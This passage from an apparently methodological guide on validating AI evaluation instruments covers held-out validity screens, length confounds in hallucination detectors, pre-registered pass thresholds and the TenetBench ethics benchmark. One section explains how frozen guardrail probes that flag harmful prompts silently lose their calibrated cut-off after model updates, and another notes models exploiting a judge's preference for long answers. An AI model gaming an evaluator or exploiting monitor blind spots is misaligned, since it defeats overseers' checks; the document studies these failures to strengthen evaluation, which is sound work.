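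The size of the effect is much less certain, because it depends on three Invalid models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, withdrew most of its correct answers and kept mostly wrong ones, giving it an AUROC of 0.031. Without it, the gap between the averages falls from 0.267 to 0.104. An earlier study had also classified Gemma 3 1B as Invalid. Applying the screen's formal rule moved it to Indeterminate, which raised d from 2.09 to 2.81. The formula for d also matters with a group this small. Calculating d from the published AUROCs with the usual sample standard deviations gives about 2.4.

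To avoid using the same answers twice, Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, ran the screen on one half and measured AUROC on the other. The effect never reversed in 1,000 splits. The median d was 1.77, and 95% of values fell between 0.95 and 3.00.

This split divides the items but keeps the same 20 models in both halves, so DeepSeek-R1 can withdraw its correct answers in both. The figure of 1.77 is evidence that the screen's labels also apply to other questions of the same kind. It doesn't show how well the screen would classify a new model, especially since Cacioli derived the screen from these 20. Splitting the models instead would have left one or two Invalid models in each half, too few for a useful estimate.

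The three Invalid models come from three different families, each of which also has Valid members, so the screen isn't just flagging one developer's models. A stronger test would settle the screen's rules first, then apply them to enough new models to include a reasonable number whose confidence is uninformative.

### Frozen guardrail probes

An instrument can keep ranking responses correctly on a new model while its cut-off stops working. Shire and Kim measured this in a November 2026 preprint, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using activation probes that flag harmful prompts. They set each probe's cut-off to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with an updated version without changing the probe or cut-off. They tested 16 public updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for 18 cases in total.

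The false-positive rate changed most when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. It rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases. In another, it fell by more than 90%, and the probe's true-positive rate fell from 0.738 to 0.365. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a published check for outdated probes, which looks for a fall in AUROC, flagged none of the 18 cases.

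To see how this can happen, suppose harmless prompts have scores that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful prompts have the same spread around an average of 2. A cut-off of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and 37% of harmful ones, and AUROC is 0.92. Now suppose an update adds 1.3 to every score. Each harmful prompt still scores above the same harmless prompts as before, so AUROC stays at 0.92, but the old cut-off now flags 15% of harmless prompts and 83% of harmful ones. These figures are close to those for the Mistral update, where the true-positive rate rose from 0.396 to 0.791.

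Updates can also widen the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim tested whether changes in the average and standard deviation of the harmless scores were enough to explain the change in the false-positive rate. Their calculation was right to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of the 63 cases for which they had registered predictions. Most of those false-positive rates had hardly changed, though, and the calculation was that accurate for 17 of the 22 that had. The calculation uses the scores from after the update, so it can't forecast the change.

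The results don't show how often updates cause this problem. In the first set of cases, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine, most of which were updates from a basic model to an instruction-following one. In a second set, chosen by a rule fixed in advance, it doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. The instruction-following models in the first set also received plain text instead of their usual chat format, which may have contributed to the increases. All the models had at most 9 billion parameters. Shire and Kim registered their predictions in their own private repository instead of a public registry.

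The same thing can happen without an update. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) tested detectors for watermarks, which are statistical patterns that mark a text as machine-generated. One detector had an average AUROC of 0.986 across eleven languages, but at a single shared cut-off its true-positive rate was 0.000 in every language. Setting a separate cut-off for each language raised the average true-positive rate to 0.799.

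A team testing on held-out models should therefore report AUROC and both error rates at the cut-off it intends to use. After an update, the team can easily check the false-positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and counting how many the instrument flags. Shire and Kim found that choosing a new cut-off from 1,000 such prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases in the first set. But the new cut-off didn't always restore detection. After the Mistral update, the probe with its new cut-off caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before. Measuring that loss also requires labelled harmful prompts.

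## Controlling for response length

An evaluation method can do well on held-out models and still measure the wrong thing. Response length is a common example, because failing answers are often longer than sound ones, whichever model wrote them. A detector of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements presented as fact) could do well by flagging long answers without checking any facts.

Suppose a team has 100 failing answers, 80 of them long, and 100 sound answers, 20 of them long. A detector that flags every long answer, and nothing else, has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.20. Pairing each failing answer with each sound answer gives 10,000 pairs.

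| Failing answer | Sound answer | Pairs | Detector's ranking |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Long | Short | 6,400 | Correct |
| Long | Long | 1,600 | Tie |
| Short | Short | 1,600 | Tie |
| Short | Long | 400 | Wrong |

Ties count half, so AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000 = 0.80. Among only the long answers, or only the short ones, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.50. Testing on a new model would not reveal that the detector relies on length if the new model's failing answers were also longer.

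### The length-only baseline

The simplest check is a length-only baseline, a detector that scores each response only by its word count. If failing responses were shorter in the development data, the team reverses the scores. It then calculates AUROC on the same responses and labels that it uses for its instrument. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't require assuming how length affects the instrument.

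*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) applied this check to hallucination detectors. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 factual questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counting as hallucinations. Each model also gave ten varied answers to every question, because several detectors measure how much a model's answers differ. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

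| Signal | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Effective rank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of the sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length among the sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Llama, the length of a single answer did worse than every detector and scored well below the four established ones, which ranged from 0.747 to 0.784. Average length came closer, and variation in length slightly beat EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of its sampled answers. On Mistral, only semantic entropy beat average length. The paper's conclusion that length rivals sophisticated detectors therefore fits Mistral better than Llama. Average length is also no easier to obtain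 than semantic entropy, since both need several answers per question.

The paper suggests that some detectors may mainly measure length, because EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. A correlation is weak evidence for this. Perplexity correlated with length just as strongly on Llama, at 0.84, but its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of raw length, so it probably also measures something else.

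Comparing an instrument with the baseline doesn't show how much of its performance comes from length. Two signals with the same AUROC may detect different failures, and a detector can beat the baseline and still depend heavily on length. In the example above, suppose a detector ranks all long answers above all short ones and separates failing from sound answers within each group with an AUROC of 0.70. Its overall AUROC is 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.70 = 0.864. The gain over the baseline's 0.80 looks small, even though the detector is moderately good at telling apart failing and sound answers of similar length.

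The baseline can also look better than it is if the reference labels depend on length. Many hallucination studies label answers with ROUGE, which measures how closely an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and count a score below 0.3 as a hallucination. Extra words lower the score. *The Illusion of Progress* found that answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3, whether or not they were correct. A detector that flagged long answers would get credit for predicting these labelling errors.

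### Stratification

Stratification means dividing the responses into groups of similar length and calculating AUROC within each group. This controls for length only if length hardly varies within a group, so the groups need to be narrow. But narrow groups may contain too few failing or sound responses for a usable estimate.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, used this method on RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which people marked statements that the supplied documents contradicted or did not support. Among the responses from Llama 2 13B, the share with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, while the best uncertainty measure they tested, AttentionScore, reached 0.69. Within the fifths, token count averaged only 0.54 to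 0.57, probably staying above 0.50 because responses in the same fifth still differed somewhat in length.

Controlling for length affected the other measures in different ways. One of the simplest, the probability the model assigned to its whole response, kept an AUROC of 0.64 or more in every fifth for Mistral 7B but fell to around chance or below on both Llama models. AttentionScore, based on the model's internal attention weights, ranged from 0.50 to 0.77 across the fifths for Llama 2 13B and did better on longer responses. A team should therefore report the result for each length group as well as the average.

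### Matching

Matching removes the difference in length from the test set. The team pairs each failing response with a sound one of similar length and drops any without a match. In the example, it could keep 20 failing and 20 sound responses from each length group, leaving 80 of the original 200. The length-only AUROC would then be 0.50 by construction.

After matching, the remaining responses are no longer typical, because most failures are long and matching discards 60 of the 80 long failing answers. If the instrument works better on long answers than on short ones, its AUROC on the matched set won't be a good estimate of its performance in ordinary use. Matching also controls only for length, so the failing and sound answers may still differ in tone, vocabulary or the way the team produced them.

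*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (Ansari and Agrahari, 2026), an October preprint by two independent researchers, used word-count bins to match sound and hallucinated answers from systems that retrieve documents before answering. It tested four models on two datasets. The sound answers came from the normal system, and the hallucinated ones contained a deliberate small change that the documents did not support, such as a different name or date. After matching, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530 in all eight combinations. Perplexity still reached 0.81 to 0.91, so length cannot explain its success on these answers.

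However, these answers were short, averaging 25 to 31 words, and contained planted errors. On 875 RAGTruth answers with naturally occurring errors, perplexity's AUROC averaged only 0.584. Perplexity also failed when the system retrieved a single passage. In two of the combinations, its AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200, so it mostly ranked answers backwards. Ansari and Agrahari suggest that the models sometimes filled in missing information from memory, which made unsupported answers easy to predict.

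### Residualising the score on length

Residualising keeps every response and adjusts the scores instead. The team fits a line that predicts the instrument's score from length, then subtracts the prediction:

residual = score − (a + b × length).

Suppose the fitted line is 2 points plus 1 point for every 100 words. A 300-word answer has a predicted score of 5, so if the instrument gave it a 6, its residual is 1. The team then calculates AUROC from the residuals.

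In a single-author preprint, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested whether various signals could separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the number of hedging expressions in Qwen3 8B's output, such as "maybe" and "wait", had an AUROC of 0.807. After residualising on length, it fell to 0.474. Althoubi concludes that the hedge count was a measure of length, since longer outputs contain more of every common word.

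A simpler adjustment, dividing the hedge count by the length, gave 0.611, so the two controls lead to different conclusions about whether any signal remains. Division removes the effect of length only if hedges increase in proportion to length. If every output had a few hedges regardless of its length, short outputs would have a higher hedge density.

Residualising assumes that a straight line describes the relationship between length and score. If scores rise quickly up to 200 words and then level off, the residuals will still contain some of the effect of length. Althoubi notes that earlier work on this method warned that a straight line may be inadequate for multi-step reasoning.

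Fitting the line to failing and sound answers together causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a detector ignores length. Its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 1 for failing answers and 0 for sound ones, whatever their length. Its AUROC is 0.76 overall and within each length group. In the example, 80% of long answers fail but only 20% of short ones do, so long answers score 0.8 on average and short ones 0.2. Residualising subtracts this difference, which lowers the AUROC to 0.67. The team would wrongly conclude that the detector depended partly on length.

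Fitting the line to the sound answers alone avoids this. In the example, sound answers have an average score of 0 at either length, so the correction subtracts nothing and AUROC stays at 0.76. The remaining assumption is that length affects the scores of failing and sound answers in the same way.

### Regression and length-controlled AlpacaEval

A regression can estimate the effects of the score and of length at the same time:

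log-odds of failure = a + b × score + c × length.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of failing divided by the probability of not failing. If b is clearly above zero, the score provides information about failure that length does not. For the example detector that ignores length, the regression would give the score its full weight, because it does not attribute the score's contribution to length. But this simple version assumes that the score is equally informative at every length, which was not true of AttentionScore on Llama 2 13B.

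The best-known use of a regression to control for length is in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models instead of validating an instrument. A judge sees a model's answer and a baseline model's answer to the same instruction and picks the better one. The result is a win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers the model. Developers could raise this rate just by making their models' answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction, which fits a logistic regression for each model. Its general form is

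log-odds that the judge prefers the model = model term + instruction term + length term.

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and is zero when they are equally long. After fitting the regression, the method sets this term to zero, predicts the judge's preference on every instruction, and averages the predictions. This estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a model is no better than the baseline, but its extra length adds 0.85 to the log-odds on every instruction. Its raw win rate is 70%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

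The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A later paper, *RainbowPO* (2024), gives the starting value as 0.93. Proprietary models generally moved up the ranking because their answers were often shorter. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* says this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

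The higher correlation is good evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to human preferences. It doesn't show that the correction removed all the influence of length, because voters may favour long answers too. The method also has to extrapolate when a model's answers are nearly always much longer than the baseline's, because it must predict how the judge would have rated short answers that the model hardly ever writes.

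More recent results suggest that a single length term may not suit every task. Althoubi measured how well output length separates right answers from wrong ones, and found AUROCs ranging from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. These figures concern correctness rather than a judge's preferences, so they don't test AlpacaEval directly, but they are a reason to estimate the effect of length separately for each type of task.

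### Rewriting the answers

All of these methods adjust for differences in length that already exist. A team can instead change the length itself by writing a longer and a shorter version of each answer, with the same claims, and running the instrument on all three. If the longer versions get higher failure scores even though the claims are the same, length affects the instrument's scores.

The test is valid only if rewriting an answer changes nothing but its length. A shorter version may lose a qualification that made a claim true, and a language model asked to expand an answer may add new claims, some of them false. Someone therefore has to check that the original label is still correct for each version.

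*The Illusion of Progress* lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating their sentences, which added no new information. On one of its datasets, this raised a measured AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964, with similar increases on the other two, so the apparent improvement came from length. But a lower quality score might be reasonable for an answer that states everything five times. A test of a judge would need more natural padding, such as a restatement of the user's question.

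The reverse design, which the REFLECT study also used, keeps the answer almost the same and adds a failure. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) used it to test rubrics (lists of grading criteria) for medical answers. The inserted errors included wrong doses and wrong diagnoses. An automatic check confirmed that each edit stayed within set limits, and a judge confirmed that the error was present and could affect care. The original and edited answers often received the same score.

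Farrow and colleagues calculated a paired AUROC on a separate set of 490 pairs, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer to the same question. It compares the two answers in a pair only with each other, so it isn't affected by some questions requiring longer answers than others. But the two answers can still differ in length, and some errors cause such differences. For example, leaving out a safety warning shortens an answer, and adding an unsupported diagnosis lengthens it. A length-only baseline is therefore useful for paired tests too.

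### When length is part of the failure

The main objection to these controls is that length may be a real sign of failure. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to be wrong. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with two claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and an answer with 20 claims about 64% of the time. If half the answers have two claims and half have 20, length alone predicts which ones contain an error with an AUROC of 0.79. Removing the effect of length would make a detector worse at finding the answers that most need checking.

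The failure being tested for can also make a response longer. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that a model may add detail to keep a false answer coherent, or that one mistake may lead to others. A sycophantic reply may be long because it contains three sentences of praise. Controlling for length would then remove part of the behaviour the instrument is supposed to detect, a mistake known as over-control.

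But length may instead predict failure because both depend on something else, such as the kind of question. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell. Six models that process images and text examined 856 chest radiographs. For each image, every model wrote a report, answered a yes-or-no question about one finding, and listed possible diagnoses, for 15,408 responses in all. An automatic check compared the findings in each response with labels taken from radiologists' reports. Responses with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without.

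A regression that used only length predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the case raised this to 0.858. Wang and Li conclude that length captures most of the predictable risk.

Their other results suggest that length mostly indicated the type of question. Averaged over the six models, hallucinations appeared in 33% of the yes-or-no answers, 87% of the reports and 95% of the lists of diagnoses. Given these rates, a detector that used only the type of question would have an AUROC of about 0.84. Within each type, length had a lower AUROC of 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for reports and 0.449 for yes-or-no answers. Because length already carried much of the same information as the type of question, the small gain from 0.843 to 0.858 doesn't mean that the type is unimportant.

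The 0.843 figure is also puzzling. Wang and Li report an AUROC of 0.782 for raw length, and a simple regression on length alone should rank the responses in nearly the same order, so its AUROC should be almost the same. They don't explain the difference.

A hospital could still use length to decide which responses to review. If its doctors asked only for diagnoses, the relevant figure would be 0.789, which may be because longer responses contain more claims. If they asked a mixture of questions, the hospital could do about as well by reviewing every report and diagnosis.

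Length can also reflect a model's refusal to answer. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty measures can pick out questions with an unclear photograph, unclear wording or a mismatch between the two. The photographs came from blind people who wanted to know what was in them. The reference labels mark unclear inputs, not wrong answers. On three of the nine models, length separated unclear photographs from clear ones better than semantic entropy did.

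| Model | Length alone | Semantic entropy | Best sampling-based measure after length control | Refusals, unclear / clear photographs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 71% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 63% / 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 46% / 2% |

These models often declined to answer when the photograph was unclear, and "The image is too blurry to read" is longer than a one-word answer. Semantic entropy may have done worse because ten refusals mean much the same thing, so they look like confident agreement. On InternVL3.5 8B, which refused only 8% of the time on unclear photographs, length had an AUROC of 0.50, and the best measure reached 0.85 after controlling for length. The figures come from about 150 questions of each kind, with margins of error of 0.04 to 0.07, so small differences between measures mean little.

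Whether to control for length here depends on the purpose. An app that asks users to retake bad photographs should use refusals, and controlling for length would discard much of that information. A team that wants to find hidden uncertainty in the answers a model does give should first exclude refusals or analyse them separately. Changing the prompt can also help. When Wang and colleagues told four models to answer briefly, refusals on unclear photographs fell from 27–71% to 11–43%, and length lost its advantage on Gemma.

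For hallucinations, a team can often answer the objection about length by labelling single claims instead of whole answers. In the example with a 5% error rate, long and short answers have the same share of false claims, so the length of an answer doesn't predict whether a claim in it is false. A detector that did well on single claims would have to recognise which ones were false.

Even a real length signal may not transfer to other tasks. Althoubi compared one set of mathematics problems with four other benchmarks and found that the AUROC of length was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other benchmarks for all eight models. In six of the eight, it fell more than the AUROC of any other signal. An evaluation method that relies on length could show a similar drop on new material.

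A team should therefore report the length-only baseline and both the ordinary and length-controlled AUROC whenever the baseline is clearly above 0.50. If the baseline is close to 0.50, the ordinary AUROC is usually enough, but the team should also plot the failure rate against length, because AUROC can miss a relationship that changes direction. In the radiograph study, hallucinations appeared in 59% of the shortest fifth of responses, 35% of the next fifth and 97% of the longest.

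Which figure should be the main one depends on what the team claims. If the team claims only that a tool can flag answers for review, the ordinary AUROC describes its performance, and the baseline shows whether a word count would do as well. If the team claims that an instrument measures hallucination or sycophancy itself, the length-controlled figure matters more. It also matters more when a team compares models, because an instrument that responds to length will give a worse score to the model that writes more, even if both models fail equally often.

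## Fixing pass thresholds before the data

A team that has followed the steps so far may have an ordinary AUROC, a length-controlled AUROC, a result for each held-out model and error rates at several cut-offs. If it waits for these figures before deciding which one matters, it can usually find one that looks good. Suppose an instrument has an ordinary AUROC of 0.84, a length-controlled AUROC of 0.66 and a true-positive rate of 0.35 at a 1% false-positive rate. The team could call the 0.84 a success, but if another figure had looked better, it might have chosen that one instead.

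Pre-registration removes this freedom by fixing both the figure and the value it must reach. A pre-registered pass threshold with a stated consequence for missing it is usually called a gate.

### What the plan has to fix

The table shows the main decisions for a hypothetical sycophancy instrument, and what the team could do if it left each one open.

| Decision | Example | If left open, the team could |
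|---|---|---|
| Models | Twelve named held-out models from four families, half of them prompted to be sycophantic | Drop a model on which the instrument fails |
| Exclusions | Leave out empty responses and report their number | Exclude responses after seeing their scores |
| Primary metric | True-positive and false-positive rates | Switch to AUROC if it looks better |
| Cut-off | Flag ratings of 6 or more | Move the cut-off to suit the test data |
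| Pass rule | The 95% interval for the true-positive rate lies above 0.70 | Count a lucky estimate as a pass |
| Controls | Length-only baseline on the same responses | Omit a baseline that does equally well |
| Consequence of failure | No published failure rates | Explain the failure away |

Small technical choices belong in the plan too. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, put the exact prompts and judging scripts in the same file as the predictions and pass criteria. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) also fixed the decoding parameters and rules for extracting an answer from a model's output. Without a fixed extraction rule, a team could decide case by case whether an ambiguous reply counted.

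The plan should also state what the team has already seen. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) disclosed in its registration that one model's overall accuracy on two benchmarks was already known. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) lists three training runs done before its plan was final and ten done after. These disclosures let readers discount any prediction that the early data might have suggested.

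Teams most easily forget to specify the consequence of failure. In *Declare and Justify*, a paper on evaluations of dangerous capabilities, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require developers to list and justify their assumptions, for example that a model which fails a test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for. If a developer can't justify these assumptions for a high-risk system, they propose that development stop. The consequence for a single instrument can be much smaller. In Zhang's study, if two judges disagreed on more than 25% of the outputs, a person had to review every disagreement before the results came out.

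### Where a threshold comes from

The best source for a pass threshold is the instrument's intended use. Suppose people will read every conversation the instrument flags, and the team wants at least half of the flags to be correct. The team expects 2% of conversations to be sycophantic and the instrument to find 80% of them. In 10,000 conversations, the instrument would then flag 160 of the 200 sycophantic ones. It can therefore wrongly flag at most 160 of the other 9,800, a false-positive rate of about 1.6%. If only 1% of conversations were sycophantic, the limit would be about 0.8%.

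A threshold can also come from a baseline. The team doesn't know in advance how well a length-only baseline will do on the test responses, so it should set a margin over the baseline instead of a fixed score. For example, it could require the instrument's AUROC to exceed the baseline's by at least 0.05 on the same responses. The margin should be large enough to justify running a judge instead of counting words.

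If human labels are the reference, the team can base the threshold on how well people agree with one another. Suppose two trained raters have a kappa of 0.72. With a threshold of 0.90, the judge would have to agree with one of these raters much better than the raters agree with each other. With a threshold of 0.40, a judge much worse than a second rater would pass. The team could set the threshold at 0.67, which allows the judge to fall 0.05 short of the raters' own agreement. Both comparisons have to use the same coefficient, since kappa and AC1 can differ widely on the same labels.

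A round number such as 0.80 needs one of these justifications. Zhang explains that a 25% disagreement threshold is high enough to allow for random differences on borderline cases and low enough to catch a systematic difference between the judges. That is better than no reason, but it would support 20% or 30% equally well. Measuring how often the judges disagreed on a pilot sample with clear answers would have justified the threshold better.

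A narrow miss is also hard to interpret when no reason was given for the threshold. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) tested its analysis code on artificial data with known answers before using real data. In one check, a fitted curve had to explain at least 0.999 of the variance, but it explained only 0.9978. Whether that shortfall of 0.0012 matters depends on how much error the later analysis can tolerate.

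### Estimates, lower bounds and several gates

A gate can apply to the estimate or to the lower limit of its confidence interval, which is much stricter. Suppose the gate is a true-positive rate of 0.80, and the team tests its instrument on 100 independent failing responses. The instrument needs to flag at least 80 of them if the gate applies to the estimate, and at least 88 if it applies to the lower limit of a 95% interval.

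| True rate | Chance of passing on the estimate | Chance of passing on the lower limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 15% | Under 1% |
| 0.80 | 56% | 3% |
| 0.85 | 93% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Over 99% | 80% |

If the threshold applies to the estimate, an instrument whose true rate equals the threshold passes about half the time (56% here, because flagging exactly 80 counts as a pass). A pass is therefore weak evidence that the true rate is at least 0.80. Requiring the lower limit to reach 0.80 gives much better evidence, but three quarters of instruments with a true rate of 0.85 would not pass. A larger test set reduces this problem because the instrument can pass by flagging 84% of 400 failing responses, instead of 88% of 100.

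A team that wants to claim a rate of at least 0.80 should require the lower limit of the interval to be at least 0.80. The estimate may be enough if the team is only deciding whether to continue developing the instrument.

Several gates are harder to pass than one. If an instrument has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent gates, its chance of passing them all is 0.9⁸, or 43%. It would need a 98.7% chance on each gate to have a 90% chance overall. In practice, the gates often use the same responses, so their results tend to be positively correlated, and the overall chance is usually higher than it would be if the gates were independent.

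The opposite rule, which counts passing any one gate as success, is too lenient. With eight gates and a 5% chance of passing each, a useless instrument would succeed 34% of the time. The plan therefore has to specify how the gates combine. One option is to attach each gate to a different claim, so that failing a gate removes only that claim.

### TenetBench and its eight checks

Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *TenetBench*, an October preprint. Their benchmark tests whether language models help professionals break their own profession's ethics code. It has 3,433 requests that conflict with a clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes, such as those for notaries, physicians and auditors. Each request has a harmless twin set in the same situation. One request might be for a client statement that lumps together items the code requires the professional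 to list separately, and its twin for a legitimate document.

The judge is Qwen3.6-27B with a fixed prompt. For each answer, it records whether the model carried out the request, whether the content conflicts with the clause, and whether the model refused or gave a warning. A fixed rule then turns these three observations into a result, so an answer that breaks the clause counts as breaking it even if it includes a warning. The main score is the share of conflicting requests on which a model's answer does not conflict with the clause. Anichkov and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting on 675 requests each.

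The researchers froze the judge before collecting any human labels on the answers and didn't change it afterwards, so they couldn't tune its prompt to the labels. Before the freeze, they tested it only on eleven constructed cases, for a total of 110 observations. The judge never missed a conflict built into a case, but this test couldn't measure false alarms.

Subject specialists then labelled 1,860 answers. Three annotators rated the answers, and an adjudicator decided the cases they left unresolved. The table lists all eight checks that Anichkov and colleagues had declared beforehand.

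| Claim | Declared threshold | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge agrees with the adjudicated human label | AC1 of at least 0.60, with targets of 0.80 for conflict and 0.70 for the other two observations | 0.894 (carried out), 0.915 (conflict), 0.926 (refusal) | Met |
| The score is more than a tendency to refuse | Refuted if refusals explain 0.90 or more of the variance in scores | 0.984 | Refuted |
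| Warnings are separable from violations | A set of conditions | Violations with a warning ranged from 1.4% to 28.3% of answers, depending on the model | Not refuted |
| Rewording a request shifts the score (a threat) | A difference of 0.087 | Role-play raised violations by 0.041; two of four contrasts not assessed | Not refuted, so the threat remains |
| A reader can find the judge's quoted evidence in the answer | At least 0.95 of quotations | 0.623 | Not met |
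| Verdicts do not depend on notes about how a task was constructed | A shift of at most 0.020 | 0.060 | Refuted |
| The judge and task generator do not favour their own model family | A shift of at most 0.05 | At most 0.040 for the judge; 0.016 ± 0.068 for the generator | Not refuted |
| The requests are plausible | At most 10% implausible, and at most 30% implausible or partly so | 0% and 0.5% | Met |

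Three of the eight checks failed, and the other five were not all clear passes. The reworded requests leave a threat to validity in place. The check for favouritism passed only on its estimate, because the interval for the task generator extends to about 0.08, beyond the declared limit of 0.05. Anichkov and colleagues acknowledge that this result limits how large the favouritism could be but doesn't establish that it is within the declared limit.

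Anichkov and colleagues archived some of their thresholds while they were still collecting the models' answers. These were the conditions for warnings and the cut-off for reworded requests, and they archived each one more than ten hours before obtaining the measurement it applies to.

The agreement result is strong, but Anichkov and colleagues took its thresholds of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 from earlier work that used Cohen's kappa and applied them to AC1 without recalculating them. AC1 is often higher than kappa when one label is common, so this made the thresholds easier to meet. They also published kappa, which was 0.726 for carrying out the request, 0.839 for conflict and 0.880 for refusal. All three would have met the same thresholds. Kappa for refusals of the harmless twins was 0.695, just under 0.70, although AC1 was 0.977.

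The annotators agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with the final label. AC1 between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.731 to 0.840 on whether an answer conflicted with the clause. The judge's higher agreement doesn't show that it is better than a specialist, because the final label has less random error than any one annotator's label. The judge and the annotators also saw the same notes about how each task was supposed to threaten the clause, which may have pushed them towards the same answers.

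### What the failed checks changed

The second check had the largest effect on the benchmark's claims. A model can avoid a conflict by refusing the request or by answering it acceptably. The share of refusals ranged from 0.7% to 66.3% across the models, but the share of acceptable answers only from 9.7% to 22.6%, so the ranking mostly reflects how often models refuse. Anichkov and colleagues withdrew the broad claim that the benchmark measures conformity with professional codes and now describe it as closer to a measure of caution in this domain.

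The caution is at least selective. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of 279 conflicting requests but only 7 of the 279 matched harmless requests, a difference of 64.5 percentage points. The median difference across all 14 combinations was 11.1 points. But the conflicting request was longer in 69.7% of pairs, so the models might have been reacting to length.

Anichkov and colleagues planned a length check in advance, separately from the eight. They matched conflicting requests and twins that differed by at most five words, and required the median difference to stay above half its original value, or 5.55 points. The check passed, with a median difference of 9.9 points on 91 matched pairs for each model. They chose five words by a mechanical rule, as the smallest window that left at least 30 pairs for every model. A ten-word window gave 8.6 points, so the rule happened to pick the more favourable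 window, though both would have passed.

The original test set had only 24 complete pairs, too few to run this check. On the released data, even a ten-word window left one model with 24 matched pairs. Anichkov and colleagues kept the criterion but changed the set of requests after seeing that there were too few pairs, which weakens the check.

The failed evidence check shows why a team needs to set its scoring rule in advance, as well as its threshold. The plan required quotations to match the answer exactly, and 62.3% did. Most of the failures occurred because the judge left out formatting symbols such as asterisks. Ignoring these symbols and accepting partial matches raised the share to 93.7%, and to 95.1% on the released part of the data. A team that had declared only "95% of quotations" could have adopted the lenient rule and reported the released data as a pass. Anichkov and colleagues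 report the check as failed and include the lenient figures alongside.

In the remaining failure, removing the notes about how a task was constructed moved a net 6% of verdicts towards "no violation". This isn't clearly a defect. Where the two versions of the judge disagreed, the human label matched the version with the notes 60 times and the version without them 17 times, but the annotators had read the notes too. The shift hardly affects the ranking, since 58 of the 59 pairs of models that differed clearly stayed in the same order.

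### Replacing the clause

None of the eight checks directly tested whether the judge used the clause. A judge could call an answer a violation only because it sounded improper. Anichkov and colleagues therefore replaced the clause for 300 answers that the judge had marked as violations, using one from another profession's code. A judge that uses the clause should usually change its verdict, because a rule for auditors seldom applies to a psychologist's letter.

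They derived the cut-off from a formula:

cut-off = 0.80 × (1 − q),

where q is the share of replacement clauses that apply to the answer anyway. The correction is sensible because a verdict of "violation" can still be right if the new clause also forbids the answer. A person read 30 pairs without knowing the verdicts and found none where the replacement applied, so the cut-off was 0.80. The factor of 0.80 itself is still a round number without a stated reason.

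The judge changed its verdict to "no violation" for 91.3% of the answers (95% interval 87.6% to 94.0%), so even the lower limit was above the pass threshold. In a control, the judge was given the original clauses again in three runs. Its verdicts were identical in all three and matched the original verdicts on 298 of the 300 answers, so random variation can't explain the result.

When the replacement clause came from the same code, the share fell to 0.687. Nine of 30 such clauses still applied to the answer, so q would be 0.30 and the formula would have given a cut-off of 0.56. The judge therefore seems to respond to what the new clause covers, not just to the change of clause.

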